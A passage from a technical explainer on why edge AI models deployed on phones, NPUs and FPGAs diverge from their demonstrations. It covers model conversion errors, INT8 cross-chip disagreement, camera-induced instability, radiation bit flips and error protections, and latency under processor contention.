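1. The developer exports the model from PyTorch to ONNX, a common file format for trained models. An operation can have slightly different definitions in the two, and a model that accepted pictures of any size may end up accepting only one size.
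2. A converter translates the ONNX file into the chip maker's format. It supports only some of the ONNX operations, so engineers have to replace the others with equivalent or nearly equivalent combinations. The converter may also rearrange the data, for example by putting the color channels last instead of first. If the camera software still puts them first, the model receives a scrambled picture.
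3. If the chip needs lower precision, the developer quantizes the model with calibration data.
4. A compiler prepares the file for one particular chip, choosing the routines that will carry out each operation and often merging several operations into one.
5. On the device, a program called the runtime loads the file and feeds it inputs. Some runtimes move operations that the NPU can't handle to the CPU without reporting it.

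To catch errors, Su and colleagues save the original model's outputs for some sample inputs and compare the converted model's outputs with them. If the chip supports 16-bit floating point, they prefer to try that format first. It needs no calibration data, so the developer can find conversion errors before rounding errors complicate the comparison.

Some differences come from the chip itself. Transformers rely heavily on the exponential function, but the vector unit in Qualcomm's NPU has no instruction for it. The software that Yang and colleagues examined writes 2^x as 2^k × 2^r, with k a whole number and r a fraction, and approximates 2^r with a polynomial of degree six. Rockchip's NPU looks the exponential up in a table. Both methods give results close to the true value, but the results may differ from each other. *MLVC*, by Pärnamaa, Lumiste and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), tested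 the functions that neural networks commonly apply between layers on Apple's NPU. It found only two that the NPU computed without error, both very simple functions that leave positive numbers unchanged.

In *Mind the Gap*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured how often such differences affect a model's final output, though on data-center and desktop chips. They combined parts of about 4,000 real models into 100,000 artificial ones, then ran these on random inputs without reducing precision. Outputs matched those from an Nvidia chip within a small tolerance for 99.8% of the models on AMD, 99.6% on Intel, 95% on Huawei and 86% on an Apple Mac. The team then compiled the 77,291 models whose outputs had agreed on all five chips. On the Apple and Huawei chips, about 2% failed to compile and about 1.1% gave different outputs after compilation.

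These percentages probably overstate the problem for well-known models, because random splicing produces unusual combinations of operations that vendors have had little reason to test. But the faults were real. For example, Apple's version of a common operation that adds a border around data overwrote the data when the border exceeded a certain size.

### Silent and loud failures

Shin gave a Qualcomm NPU an already quantized version of ResNet-50 that scored 75.3% on a desktop CPU. Qualcomm's software compiled and ran it without an error message, but ignored the quantization scales in the file and used others. Accuracy fell to 0.5%, or 5 correct pictures in 1,000, where guessing would get about 1. DEEPX's compiler rejected the same class of file. When Shin instead supplied the unquantized model and used each vendor's own tools to quantize it, accuracy was 73.5% on the Qualcomm chip and 76.6%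 on the DEEPX chip.

DEEPX's failure produces an error message, and the engineer has to fix the problem before there is anything to install. Qualcomm's failure produced no error message, so the broken model could have gone into a product. The usual pre-release checks wouldn't necessarily catch it, since the model compiles, runs and returns a category for every picture at a normal speed.

The two perplexities over 1,000 in the phone experiment are another example. The same quantized models worked correctly on the phones' CPUs and GPUs, but on the NPU, one framework's code read data from outside the intended memory area. The phones still produced text, at up to 9 tokens per second for the larger model, so a test that measured only speed would have missed the fault. Wen and colleagues similarly found that when a model tried to read beyond the end of a table, Nvidia and Intel chips stopped with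 an error, while AMD's often continued and returned output that could look correct.

Even researchers who study such differences can miss a silent failure at first. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) tried to compare two sets of arithmetic routines on a Raspberry Pi. The runtime accepted their request for the second set but kept using the first. They discovered this from the records of individual runs and had to discard the comparison.

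Testing the device on a few dozen labeled pictures is enough to reveal a collapse in accuracy to 0.005. Smaller losses are harder to detect. In a test with 1,000 pictures, a model with a true accuracy of 75% can score almost 3 points higher or lower by chance, which is enough to hide a 2-point loss from a conversion error. Comparing the device's answers with the original model's, picture by picture, is more sensitive and also reveals differences that don't affect accuracy.

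### The same file on different chips

Shin used this kind of comparison to test the common assumption that a developer can quantize a model once and run the same file anywhere. The processors all ran one ResNet-50 file with its quantization scales stored inside, but they used different kernels, the low-level routines that carry out a layer's arithmetic on a particular chip. For each pair of processors, Shin counted how many of 1,000 pictures received the same label.

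| Processors compared | Same integer kernel? | Same label, FP32 | Same label, INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson CPU and Raspberry Pi 5 | Yes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| NXP i.MX8M Nano and Raspberry Pi 5 | No | 1,000 | 965 |
| NXP i.MX8M Nano and Intel Core i9 | No | 1,000 | 961 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 and Intel Core i9 | No | 1,000 | 958 |
| Jetson GPU and Jetson CPU | No | 1,000 | 961 |

In FP32, the processors' labels all matched. In INT8, they all matched only for the pair of processors that shared a kernel. The other pairs disagreed on 35 to 42 pictures, whether the two processors were in separate computers or on the same board. A DEEPX chip and a Raspberry Pi disagreed on 61 pictures, but that comparison is less controlled because DEEPX's compiler sets its own quantization scales.

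The INT8 model gave different results on the Jetson's GPU and CPU for 39 pictures, but its accuracy was similar on both, at 76.2% on the GPU and 75.0% on the CPU. Those two figures alone would hardly reveal how often the results differed.

Integer arithmetic can cause more disagreement between chips than floating-point arithmetic, even though computers add integers exactly and round floating-point numbers at every step. According to Shin, the differences arise after the addition. A layer multiplies 8-bit numbers and adds the products exactly in a 32-bit total, then converts the total back to an 8-bit number by multiplying it by a ratio of scales and rounding. If the exact result is very close to 24.5, tiny differences in how two kernels compute the ratio can give 24 on one chip and 25 on the other. In FP32 such a difference stays at roughly one part in ten million, but in INT8 it becomes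 a whole step, or 1/255 of the range. Later layers can enlarge it, and the label changes if two categories were nearly tied. Pärnamaa and colleagues also warn that these off-by-one errors can build up until quantized models diverge more than floating-point ones.

When Shin forced every scale to be a power of two on the Raspberry Pi and the Intel chip, agreement fell from 958 pictures to 919 or 869, depending on how the scales were rounded. The coarser scales had made the differences larger. The method is meant to reduce differences by turning the multiplication into a shift of bits, which every chip should perform identically. Teng-Ruei Chen had shown that this works for two kernels on a single GPU.

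Different runtime versions probably don't explain why the Intel chip and the Raspberry Pi disagreed on 42 pictures. Shin points out that the Raspberry Pi and the Jetson CPU also ran different versions, yet gave exactly the same labels. The table provides stronger evidence if all its rows used the same file and pictures. In that case, the Jetson CPU must also have disagreed with the Intel chip on 42 pictures, even though those two ran the same version.

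The evidence is also thin in other ways. It comes from a single-author preprint, for which Shin tested one unit of each device. The label counts come from one classifier and 1,000 pictures, and the claim that a shared kernel guarantees identical labels is based on a single pair. Shin inferred the rounding explanation from outputs without inspecting the kernels' code.

### An ARM study with the opposite finding

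Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that INT8 is reproducible and FP32 is unreliable. They used Raspberry Pis, which have ARM processors like those common in phones and small devices. On a Raspberry Pi 5, they ran a small classifier with two different sets of kernels. In FP32, the outputs differed on all 1,000 test pictures, and on average only 15 of the 23 bits that hold a number's digits matched. In INT8, the outputs were identical to the last bit, both between the two sets of kernels and across four Raspberry Pi models.

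The two studies' FP32 results are compatible because Shin compared labels, while Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra compared exact outputs. In their FP32 test, the labels also matched for every picture. A change in confidence from 0.8312345 to 0.8312349 almost never changes which category ranks first.

The INT8 results depend on which kernels the chips used. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra ran two larger classifiers on a Raspberry Pi 4 and a Raspberry Pi 5. Timings indicated that the boards used different instructions, yet every output matched on 500 pictures per model, as did all the intermediate results that were checked. This is partly because the 32-bit totals are exact on both boards. No product exceeds 16,256, so even 2,048 of them add up to about 33 million, far below the limit of about 2.1 billion. The conversion back to 8 bits also has to match. Both kernels came from the same library,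 XNNPACK, which probably rounds the same way on both boards. But sharing a library doesn't guarantee matching results. Shin's CPUs all used Microsoft's MLAS, which has different kernels for different processors, and the labels differed whenever the kernels did.

Older Intel chips may also compute some totals incorrectly. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra argue from Intel's documentation, without having tested an Intel chip, that these chips first add pairs of products in 16 bits, where the largest possible total is 32,767. A pair such as 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 comes to 36,900, so the chip would store 32,767 instead. A newer instruction avoids this, but Shin's Core i9 lacks it. The Core i9's disagreements with the two ARM boards may therefore come partly from wrong totals and not only from rounding.

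The studies conflict on whether a Cortex-A53 processor (in the NXP board) and a Cortex-A76 (in the Raspberry Pi 5) give the same results under ONNX Runtime. Shin found that 35 labels differed between the two. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra found identical INT8 outputs, but they used a much smaller model and different versions of the runtime. They also report that one version they examined used the same generic kernels on every ARM chip. If the versions in their main test did too, they were comparing processors that ran the same kernels, and their result doesn't conflict with Shin's. Neither study establishes this.

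If all of an operator's devices have ARM processors and use XNNPACK, an INT8 model will probably give identical answers on all of them. If the devices use MLAS with different kernels, or if some use a GPU or another vendor's NPU, the operator should expect the answers to differ on a few percent of images.

Even when a model gives the same answers on every device, those answers can differ from the ones in the demonstration. In the ARM study, quantization changed the label on 8.0% and 6.8% of pictures for the two larger classifiers, and the affected pictures were the same on both boards. For the small classifier, it changed the label on 2.7% of pictures, mostly ones on which the FP32 version had not been confident.

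### Equal accuracy and equal answers

Two builds of a model can have the same accuracy and still disagree often. Suppose that, on n pictures, only the first build is right on a of them, only the second is right on b, and on c both are wrong but in different ways. Then

difference in accuracy = (a − b) / n

and

share of different answers = (a + b + c) / n.

Two builds have the same accuracy if the number of pictures only the first gets right equals the number only the second gets right, however large those numbers are. Two builds that are each 75% accurate can therefore disagree on up to half the pictures. In a milder case, Michelson and colleagues' drone questions, the Mac and the board had nearly equal totals but gave different answers to one question in nine.

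This is harmless for many purposes. If a wildlife camera confuses two species of deer as often as the reference model does, but on different pictures, it is just as useful for counting deer.

A model can give different answers on two devices even if its accuracy is the same on both, which matters when someone relies on a particular answer. A developer may have checked on a workstation that the model recognizes a child partly hidden behind a parked car, but the model may still miss the child on a device with different kernels. After an accident, investigators who replay the recorded pictures on a desktop computer may not reproduce the error. Even when every label is the same, a system that compares a confidence score with a threshold can behave differently if the score crosses that threshold.

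Some cars are designed with redundant computers that analyze the same input, and a disagreement between them is treated as a sign of a fault. Engineers often choose two different kinds of chip so that a single design flaw can't disable both. But different chips usually run different kernels, so two healthy computers can disagree. If two INT8 detectors disagreed on 4% of pictures at 30 pictures a second, the car would register a false fault more than once a second. The actual rate could be much lower or higher, because a car's detector has a different task from sorting ImageNet pictures into 1,000 categories, many of them similar. Designers have to measure how often two healthy computers disagree before they can decide what counts as a fault.

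In video compression, small numerical differences between chips can ruin the whole output. Pärnamaa and colleagues encoded a video with a neural network on an Apple NPU and decoded it on an Intel one. The decoded video was completely corrupted, even with a quantized version of the network. The decoder has to compute exactly the same probabilities as the encoder to interpret the compressed data. One slightly different number makes it decode the data that follows incorrectly, and each later frame builds on the damaged one.

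Integer arithmetic is supposed to prevent this, but the team could not rely on it across vendors. Apple's NPUs before 2024 emulate 8-bit arithmetic with 16-bit floating point, and chips that do use real 8-bit arithmetic round and combine operations in different ways. No common standard specifies the exact result. The team therefore gave up on exact agreement. Their encoder instead sends the sensitive numbers along with the video, so the decoder doesn't have to compute them. This takes extra data. The pictures on the two devices still drift apart slowly, so the encoder also sends a complete new frame at regular intervals.

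## Noise and faults in sensors and processors

The third premise of the inference is that the sensors and the processor add no errors. People use the term "hardware noise" for several problems that need different tests. Two cameras can produce different pictures of the same scene. A bit in a chip can flip without permanent damage, which engineers call a soft error. Over time, chips also wear out, lenses get dirty and pixels fail.

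### Five phones photographing one screen

Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, tested how much a classifier's predictions depend on the camera. They ran one MobileNetV2 model, with fixed parameters, on photographs from a Samsung Galaxy S10, an iPhone XR and phones from LG, HTC and Motorola. The phones, mounted in a darkened room, photographed the same pictures on a computer screen from five angles. The pictures showed backpacks, purses, and water, beer and wine bottles. The team checked the predictions by hand and accepted overlapping labels, such as "red wine" for a bottle of red wine.

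For 14–17% of the pictures, the model was right on at least one phone and wrong on at least one other, even though its accuracy was between 59% and 64% on every phone. Cidon and colleagues call this percentage "instability". It excludes pictures that the model got wrong on every phone, even if the wrong answers differed.

These figures also imply that the model got between about 49% and 59% of the pictures right on all five phones. The share can't be higher than the worst phone's score, 59%. The best phone was right on about 64%, so if 15% of the pictures were unstable, at least 49% were right on every phone. A developer who wants to promise that an app will recognize an object on any of these phones can therefore claim only a success rate in this range.

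A model can label the same object differently even when the photographs come from a single phone. The Galaxy S10 took two photographs of a water bottle about a second apart, without anyone touching the phone, and the model labeled one "bubble" and the other "water bottle". But labels disagreed much less often between repeated photographs from one phone than between photographs from different phones.

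To find the cause, the team varied one step at a time. A phone's image signal processor (ISP) turns raw sensor readings into a picture through steps such as correcting colors and reducing noise. The phone then compresses the picture into a file. The team tested compression and the ISP using raw photographs from the iPhone and the Samsung, and tested the processor by sending ready-made picture files to five other phones.

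| What differed | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| The whole phone (five phones) | 59–64% | 14–17% |
| JPEG quality (three settings) | 54.0–54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP, HEIF) | 53.9–55.2% | 9.66% |
| Conversion of raw data (two programs) | 49.96% and 54.75% | 14.11% |
| Processor and operating system (five phones) | not reported | 0.64% |

The figure for raw conversion is an estimate of the ISP's effect. The team did not have full access to any phone's ISP, so they used two desktop programs, Adobe Photoshop and ImageMagick, instead. Real ISPs may differ from each other by more or less than these programs do.

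The effects can't be added up, since file format and raw conversion alone would total almost 24%, more than the instability of whole phones. They probably overlap because any small disturbance changes the answer on the same borderline pictures. The model had low confidence on most unstable pictures, about equally low whether its answer was right or wrong. Discarding low-confidence answers would therefore remove much of the instability, but not all of it, because on a noticeable group of pictures the model had very high confidence on one phone and low confidence on another.

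The processors had almost no effect. The only differences came from the Huawei and Xiaomi phones, which decoded JPEG files into slightly different pixels. These differences disappeared when the team used PNG files. This fits Shin's finding that classifiers running in floating point give the same labels on different chips. With 8-bit integers, the labels can also depend on the chip.

*Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* extends the lesson to industrial cameras by argument, without new measurements. The percentages may not hold elsewhere, because they come from phones sold before 2020 photographing five categories of object on a flat screen in a dark room. Cidon and colleagues left differences in lenses and lighting to later work, and those differences could increase instability in real scenes. A more accurate model with fewer borderline pictures might be more stable, though.

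### Training a model to tolerate different cameras

Cidon and colleagues reduced instability by training the model on pairs of pictures, an original x and a slightly altered version x′. The model minimizes

L(x, x′) = L₀(x) + α × Lₛ(x, x′).

L₀ is the usual penalty for a wrong label. Lₛ is a penalty for treating the two versions differently, and α sets its weight. The team measured that difference by comparing either the model's output probabilities or the inputs to its last layer.

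After ordinary extra training on Samsung photographs, instability between the Samsung and the iPhone was 7.22%. Pairing each Samsung photograph with its iPhone equivalent reduced it to 3.91%. Developers can't photograph everything with every phone, but ten iPhone photographs per category worked nearly as well, giving 4.22%. Randomly changing the color, contrast, brightness and compression of the Samsung photographs, without using any from the iPhone, gave 4.52%, compared with 6.62% for ordinary training in the same set-up. Accuracy also rose slightly.

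According to the paper's abstract, the method reduces instability by 75%. That figure appears to compare the best result with the roughly 15% instability measured before any extra training. Compared with ordinary extra training, the best result reduces instability by 46%, so much of the improvement came from training the model on phone photos.

Two other remedies helped less or suit only some tasks. Feeding the model raw photographs, all converted by the same program, reduced instability by 11.5%, but only two of the five phones could supply them. Counting an answer as correct if the right category was among the model's top three reduced instability by about 30%. That may suit a search app whose user can pick from a list, but not a drone that has to act on one answer.

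A manufacturer can also put different ISPs into phones sold under the same name, and an ISP may process pictures differently depending on the scene. If an update changes the ISP's settings, the model's answers can change even if the model stays the same. Tests therefore have to use the same camera and camera software that will be used in the field.

### What a flipped bit does

Cosmic rays produce neutrons in the atmosphere, and protons and heavier particles hit satellites directly. When one of these particles strikes a chip, it can release enough electric charge to turn a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Lowering a chip's supply voltage to save power makes bit flips more likely, because a smaller disturbance is enough to change a bit.

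The effect depends on which bit flips. An FP32 number has one bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the digits. A weight of 0.5 has a stored exponent of 01111110. If the top bit of the exponent flips, the weight is multiplied by 2¹²⁸ and becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸, far larger than anything it will be added to. If the last of the 23 digit bits flips instead, the weight becomes 0.50000006, and the model's answer will almost certainly stay the same.

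An 8-bit integer limits the error a flipped bit can cause. The number 5 is stored as 00000101, and its top bit counts for −128, so flipping that bit gives −123. This is the largest error a single flip can cause, about half the integer's range. A model quantized to 8 bits also takes up a quarter of the memory of a 32-bit one, so there are fewer bits for a particle to hit, but a flip in any one of them is more likely to matter. *High Energy and Thermal Neutrons Sensitivity of Google Tensor Processing Units* (Rech Junior, Malde and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which a fault was about twice as likely to cause a wrong detection at 16-bit precision as at 32-bit.

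The 32-bit totals in an 8-bit chip, which it keeps in registers called accumulators, are vulnerable too. For example, an accumulator might hold 400, which the chip divides by 16 to get 25. If the lowest bit flips, the total becomes 401, and the result after division still rounds to 25. But if a bit worth about a million flips, the result is 65,561, which the chip clips to 127.

Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, simulated single-event bit flips in an 8-bit accelerator. They ran each picture once without a fault, then repeatedly with one random bit flipped in a chosen register at a random moment. Flips in the 8-bit registers rarely made the network choose the wrong category. The accumulator was the most sensitive part because it can hold large numbers and keeps a running total for a long time.

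The effect of accumulator flips depended on the network. In a simple network for recognizing handwritten digits, 25% of flips changed the category. In LeNet, a small convolutional network for the same task, about 2.5% did. The share rose to 30% when a modified LeNet classified small color photographs, on which it was only 70.8% accurate, compared with 98.6% on digits. Jonckers and colleagues think the less accurate network had smaller margins between categories, so smaller errors could change the chosen category. Their explanation resembles the one for unstable photographs. It also suggests that a model made less accurate by shrinking may be more vulnerable to flips, although the simulation did not test this directly.

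### How often flips cause wrong answers on the ground

Natural flips are too rare to wait for, so researchers put chips in particle beams. They divide the number of errors by the number of particles per square centimeter to get a cross section, an area that expresses how easily the chip is upset. Then

errors per hour in use = cross section × particles per square centimeter per hour in use.

*Evaluation of Xilinx Deep Learning Processing Unit under Neutron Irradiation* (Agiakatsikas, Foutris and colleagues, 2022) reports a three-hour test of a commercial accelerator running the classifier ResNet-50 in a neutron beam. The accelerator ran on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits are set by the contents of its memory, so a bit flip can change the circuit as well as the data. The beam caused an estimated 0.69 bit flips in the accelerator per classification.

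Of 5,896 classifications, 50.3% were exactly right, and 48.9% had slightly wrong numbers but the right category. The other 46 (0.78%) had the wrong category, so at most about one flip in a hundred changed the category. The share with slightly wrong numbers is probably inflated, because the team did not repair flips as they occurred and a single flip could affect many runs. But they restarted the board after every wrong category, so those 46 errors are separate events.

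The cross section for wrong categories was 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ square centimeters. Rech Junior and colleagues give the natural flux on the ground as 13 neutrons per square centimeter per hour, which implies about 11 wrong categories per billion hours, or one in about 10,000 years on one device. A million devices running continuously would produce one roughly every four days. On the ground, soft errors therefore add almost nothing to the average gap between demonstrations and the field, because the model makes far more mistakes without them. The concern is that one of these rare errors could cause an accident, or that a flip could persist. In this accelerator, a flip that has changed the circuit remains until someone reloads or repairs it, and at 30 pictures a second, an hour's delay affects 108,000 pictures.

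Rech Junior and colleagues tested Google's Coral Edge TPU, an 8-bit integer chip made for edge devices. Four of these chips spent 241 hours in a neutron beam, equivalent to about 30 million years of exposure on the ground. The chips made many errors, but most only slightly changed the output of a convolution and did not affect the final detection or category. Depthwise convolutions, which MobileNet uses to reduce computation, had a higher error rate than standard ones. Rech Junior and colleagues write that wrong detections and categories on modern chips are still too frequent for safety-critical use.

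*Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU* (Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues, 2025) reports 266 hours of tests on six transformers, using the same type of chip. The paper gives the equivalent natural exposure as 258 billion years, but its own figures make it 258 billion hours, or about 29 million years. A standard transformer with 16 attention heads, the units that relate parts of the picture to each other, had five times the error rate of a smaller one with eight. The main transformer layers produced the most errors, but errors were more likely to change the category if they occurred in the first step, which divides the picture into patches and encodes them as numbers. Using convolutions for that step reduced the error rate, so protecting a small part of the model may give designers most of the benefit of protecting all of it.

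### Tests for use in space

*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard a wrong answer can be to notice. The team ran a small classifier on an inexpensive FPGA board under a proton beam. It classified the same ten pictures repeatedly, in blocks of 100 answers, and the team reloaded the accelerator after each block. The beam interrupted the work seven times. Two interruptions required only a program restart, four required a reboot or reset, and after the last the board worked again only once the team had stopped the beam and cycled the power.

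In one block, the first 61 answers were correct and the next 39 were all "bird", though none of the ten pictures showed a bird. The program kept running, each answer arrived after the usual 23 to 24 milliseconds, the operating system logged no related error, and the power readings were normal. A memory test had passed just before the block, but it covered only 0.5% of the memory. The team noticed the fault only because they knew the right answers. Requiring several successive answers to agree would not have caught it, because the wrong answers were all the same.

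Memon and colleagues had a record of 6,200 answers, of which 42 were wrong. They count the 42 as two events because one lingering fault can produce many wrong answers. In one event, 39 answers were wrong over about 0.9 seconds, until the scheduled reload. The next block failed to start, so the reload may not have cured the fault. The other event was three wrong answers in a different block.

All the interruptions and wrong answers began while a wide beam covered both the processor and the neighboring memory chip, which had no error correction, and none began under a narrower beam aimed at the processor. The memory is a likely cause, but the team ran the wide-beam tests later, when the board had absorbed more radiation, so they could not identify the cause.

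Google has tested a much larger chip for proposed data centers in orbit. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) reports about one silent error per 17 rad, a unit of absorbed radiation. The team expects the chip to absorb about 150 rad a year behind heavy shielding in low orbit, which would cause about nine silent errors. The paper gives this rate as one error in 3 million answers, assuming one answer per second. At 30 answers per second, the rate would be about one in 100 million, but the chip would still make about nine errors a year. The team considers this probably acceptable for producing answers, but not necessarily for training models.

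At the same yearly dose, Memon and colleagues' board would have an episode of wrong answers about once every five years. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only two episodes, which give a 95% range of about 17 months to 42 years. It also covers only protons. The two rates measure different things, because Memon and colleagues recorded only changes of category.

Computers in orbit have worked for long periods without visible trouble. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes an Nvidia Jetson TX2 NX that trained and ran a model on a spacecraft. Checks of every file after 6 and 12 months found no corruption, and the experiments showed no sign of radiation effects. But the computer was off most of the time, and nobody tested whether its graphics processor was calculating correctly. Given the example of the 39 birds, the fact that a computer seems to run normally is weak evidence that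 its answers are right.

If a neuromorphic chip, which imitates the electrical pulses of nerve cells, learns while in use, a temporary fault could affect its later behavior. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026), which describes a neutron test of such a design, reports that researchers have no widely accepted open method for testing neuromorphic chips that learn.

### Parts that wear out

Radiation also causes lasting damage by building up charge in a chip's insulating layers. In the Google test, the memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rad, well above the 750 rad expected over five years. The other tests still ran correctly at 15,000 rad, though on a single chip. Cheaper edge chips may not last as long. Jonckers and colleagues cite proton tests in which Google's Edge TPU and Intel's Myriad X vision chip proved suitable only for short missions in low orbit. The vision chip in the European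 cloud-sorting satellite was not designed to withstand radiation, and Miller and Lohn expect that a longer mission would need a radiation-hardened chip.

On the ground, heat and humidity age electronics. Google publishes the expected failure rate of its Coral Edge TPU chip at several internal temperatures. These figures apply only if the device around the chip manages the chip's heat, so a buyer can't rely on them for a chip in a sealed box in the sun.

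Dirt on a camera lens blurs or hides the same part of every picture, and a damaged pixel can stay dark or bright in every frame. These faults are more troublesome than random noise because they repeat. Suppose a detector misses an object in 10% of frames, and the system raises an alarm if it finds the object in any of five frames. If the misses are independent, the detector misses the object in all five frames once in 100,000 times, but if dirt covers the object, it can miss it in all five every time. An operator can look for these faults by comparing pictures of different scenes, since the dirt and bad pixels stay in the same place.

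A demonstration with a new, clean camera can't reveal any of this, so the developer has to repeat the test with used or deliberately soiled cameras.

### Protections and what they cost

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules out radiation-hardened chips, like those in the Perseverance rover, for affordable AI computing in orbit. Designers who use ordinary chips have to detect and correct errors in other ways.

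Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. A common version adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, so it needs 12.5% more memory. It can correct one flipped bit in each group and detect two. In Agiakatsikas and colleagues' test, similar protection of the processor's caches kept the operating system running throughout. But many low-power devices leave some of their memory unprotected. The input buffers of the Edge TPU have no error correction, and the memory chip on Memon and colleagues' board couldn't support it.

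Error correction can leave a fault in place. On Memon and colleagues' board, the processor's internal memory corrected the value it delivered but didn't rewrite the stored copy, and it reported an error at the same address in nine blocks. If a second bit in the same group had flipped, the memory could not have corrected the error. Designers prevent this by scrubbing, which means regularly reading and rewriting the memory. Error correction also doesn't fix arithmetic mistakes. Google's team found wrong results that its chip's memory had not flagged, and concluded that most silent errors came from the logic and the small memories beside it.

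A range check compares each intermediate result with the largest value seen in normal operation, then clips or reports anything beyond it. It needs only one comparison per result, whereas a layer with 3 × 3 grids and 128 input channels needs 1,152 multiplications per result. The check works well when a fault changes a weight to 10³⁸. It is much weaker for 8-bit numbers, because a faulty value such as −123 is still within the legal range. If the limit is too tight, the check will also clip unusual but correct results.

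A checksum can catch arithmetic errors that stay within range. Suppose a layer has two inputs, 5 and 6, and two outputs:

1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17 and 3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39.

A chip can check a layer's calculation by working out the sum of its outputs in two ways. Suppose the inputs are 5 and 6, and the outputs are 1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17 and 3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39, which add up to 56. The designer stores the sum of the weights for each input in advance, 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 + 4 = 6, and the chip calculates 4 × 5 + 6 × 6, which is also 56. If a weight or an output has changed, the two totals will normally differ, and the chip can repeat the calculation. For a layer with 128 outputs, the check adds less than 1% to the number of multiplications. It can't detect a corrupted input, because both totals use it, and with floating-point numbers the designer has to allow for rounding. Jonckers and colleagues recommend a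 check of this kind instead of full duplication.

Duplicate computation means running the whole model twice and comparing the answers. It doubles the energy per answer and shows when the two runs disagree, but not which is right. A third run allows a majority vote, at three times the energy of a single run. Small devices have little energy to spare. A drone that can only just run a detector needing 105 billion calculations per picture would have to switch to a detector needing half as many in order to run it twice. It would probably lose accuracy on every flight to guard against a rare fault.

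Running the model twice on the same chip can also miss a persistent fault, because both runs can return the same wrong label. Using a second chip for one of the runs avoids this, but two different kinds of chip can disagree even when both are working correctly.

Memon and colleagues recommend checking the content of the answers from end to end. One way is to insert test pictures with known answers. If one picture in every hundred were a test, their accelerator would need about 1% more computing, and the check would reveal a lasting fault within about 2.4 seconds. The test pictures must come from at least two categories, because a chip that always answered "bird" would pass a test that used only birds. This check does not test the camera, because the test pictures enter the system after it. Comparing duplicate processors can also miss camera faults, because processors that share a dirty lens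 will agree on the same wrong answer.

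## Late answers

An accurate answer is useless if it arrives too late to act on. Inferring field performance from a demonstration therefore depends on a fourth premise, that the device answers in time. Accuracy and mAP scores don't measure response time.

### Latency, throughput and deadlines

Latency is the time between an input and the answer computed from it, and throughput is the number of answers per second. A chip that works on several pictures at once can have a high throughput even if each answer takes a long time. In Shin's tests, a three-core DEEPX NPU classified 1,079 pictures a second, or about one every 0.9 milliseconds, but each answer took about 2.9 milliseconds to compute and send back. *Chanakya* (2021), a paper on real-time perception, notes that extra processors raise throughput without reducing latency.

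A deadline is the latest time at which an answer is still useful. A robot that adjusts its motors ten times a second needs each answer within 100 milliseconds. A car at 100 km/h travels 2.8 meters in that time.

Published latencies often cover only part of the delay. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) measured from the moment the image was already in memory, so its figures leave out the camera's delay. They do include preparing the image for the model, and moving that step from the CPU to the graphics processor (GPU) saved 21 milliseconds. To get the full delay, a buyer has to add the delays of the camera and of the brakes or motors.

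*DrivingBench* (2026) measured end-to-end delays on a real Toyota Corolla, though with large models rather than onboard ones. With the fastest model, Astra, the car typically traveled about 4 meters between the capture of the last picture the model had seen and the start of the next command. Stopping to wait for a slow model makes the next steering change slower, because this car's power steering turns the wheels only once the car is rolling. A steering change took about 4 seconds from a standstill and 1.9 seconds on the move.

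Developers usually report the average latency, which can hide late answers. Suppose a detector takes 20 milliseconds for 99 pictures out of 100 and 200 milliseconds for the other. The average is 21.8 milliseconds, well within the 33 milliseconds available at 30 pictures a second, yet the detector misses its deadline about every 3.3 seconds. Engineers therefore also measure tail latency, such as the 99th percentile (P99), the response time that only 1 answer in 100 exceeds.

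One late answer may do no harm if the previous one is still roughly right, but in practice late answers cluster. If they were independent and 1 in 100 was late, two in a row would occur about every five and a half minutes. Li and colleagues note that some detectors take longer when a scene contains many objects. A crowded street stays crowded for a while, so slow answers come one after another when there are the most objects to hit.

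### Competition for the same processor

The programs on a device share its processor cores and its connection to memory. A model that had both to itself in a demonstration may have to wait for them in the field.

*When Correct Outputs Aren't Enough* (Swami, 2026) tested this on a Jetson Orin Nano with a 100-millisecond deadline. The same MobileNetV2 classifier ran once on the GPU and once on the CPU, while other programs loaded the CPU, filled half the memory, used the disk and kept four Bluetooth connections open.

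| Latency in milliseconds | GPU | CPU |
|---|---|---|
| Average, no other load | 10.6 | 14.5 |
| Average, CPU 75% busy | 10.6 | 73.7 |
| Average, all loads together | 10.6 | 104.0 |
| P99, all loads together | 10.9 | 165.1 |

Under load, each category's probability stayed within 2.5 percentage points of its value without load, so both versions would have passed an accuracy test.

Swami's article describes the CPU version as failing once in a hundred answers, but its plotted distribution crosses the deadline at the 75th percentile, so about a quarter of the answers were late. The average, at over 100 milliseconds, would have been enough to reveal the problem. P99 would have been more informative at 75% CPU load, where the average was well within the deadline, but the article doesn't give P99 for that load.

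This is one independent engineer's article about one board. Swami attributes the difference mainly to the GPU's reserved access to memory, but the two versions also used different software and numerical precision. None of the competing programs ran on the GPU, so the steady 10.9 milliseconds doesn't show how the GPU version would perform with a second model running on the same GPU.

*Are We Ready for Vision-Centric Driving Streaming Perception?* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark that runs a car's object detector while the same GPU handles a chosen number of classification tasks. A developer can increase the load step by step and see when the detector falls behind.

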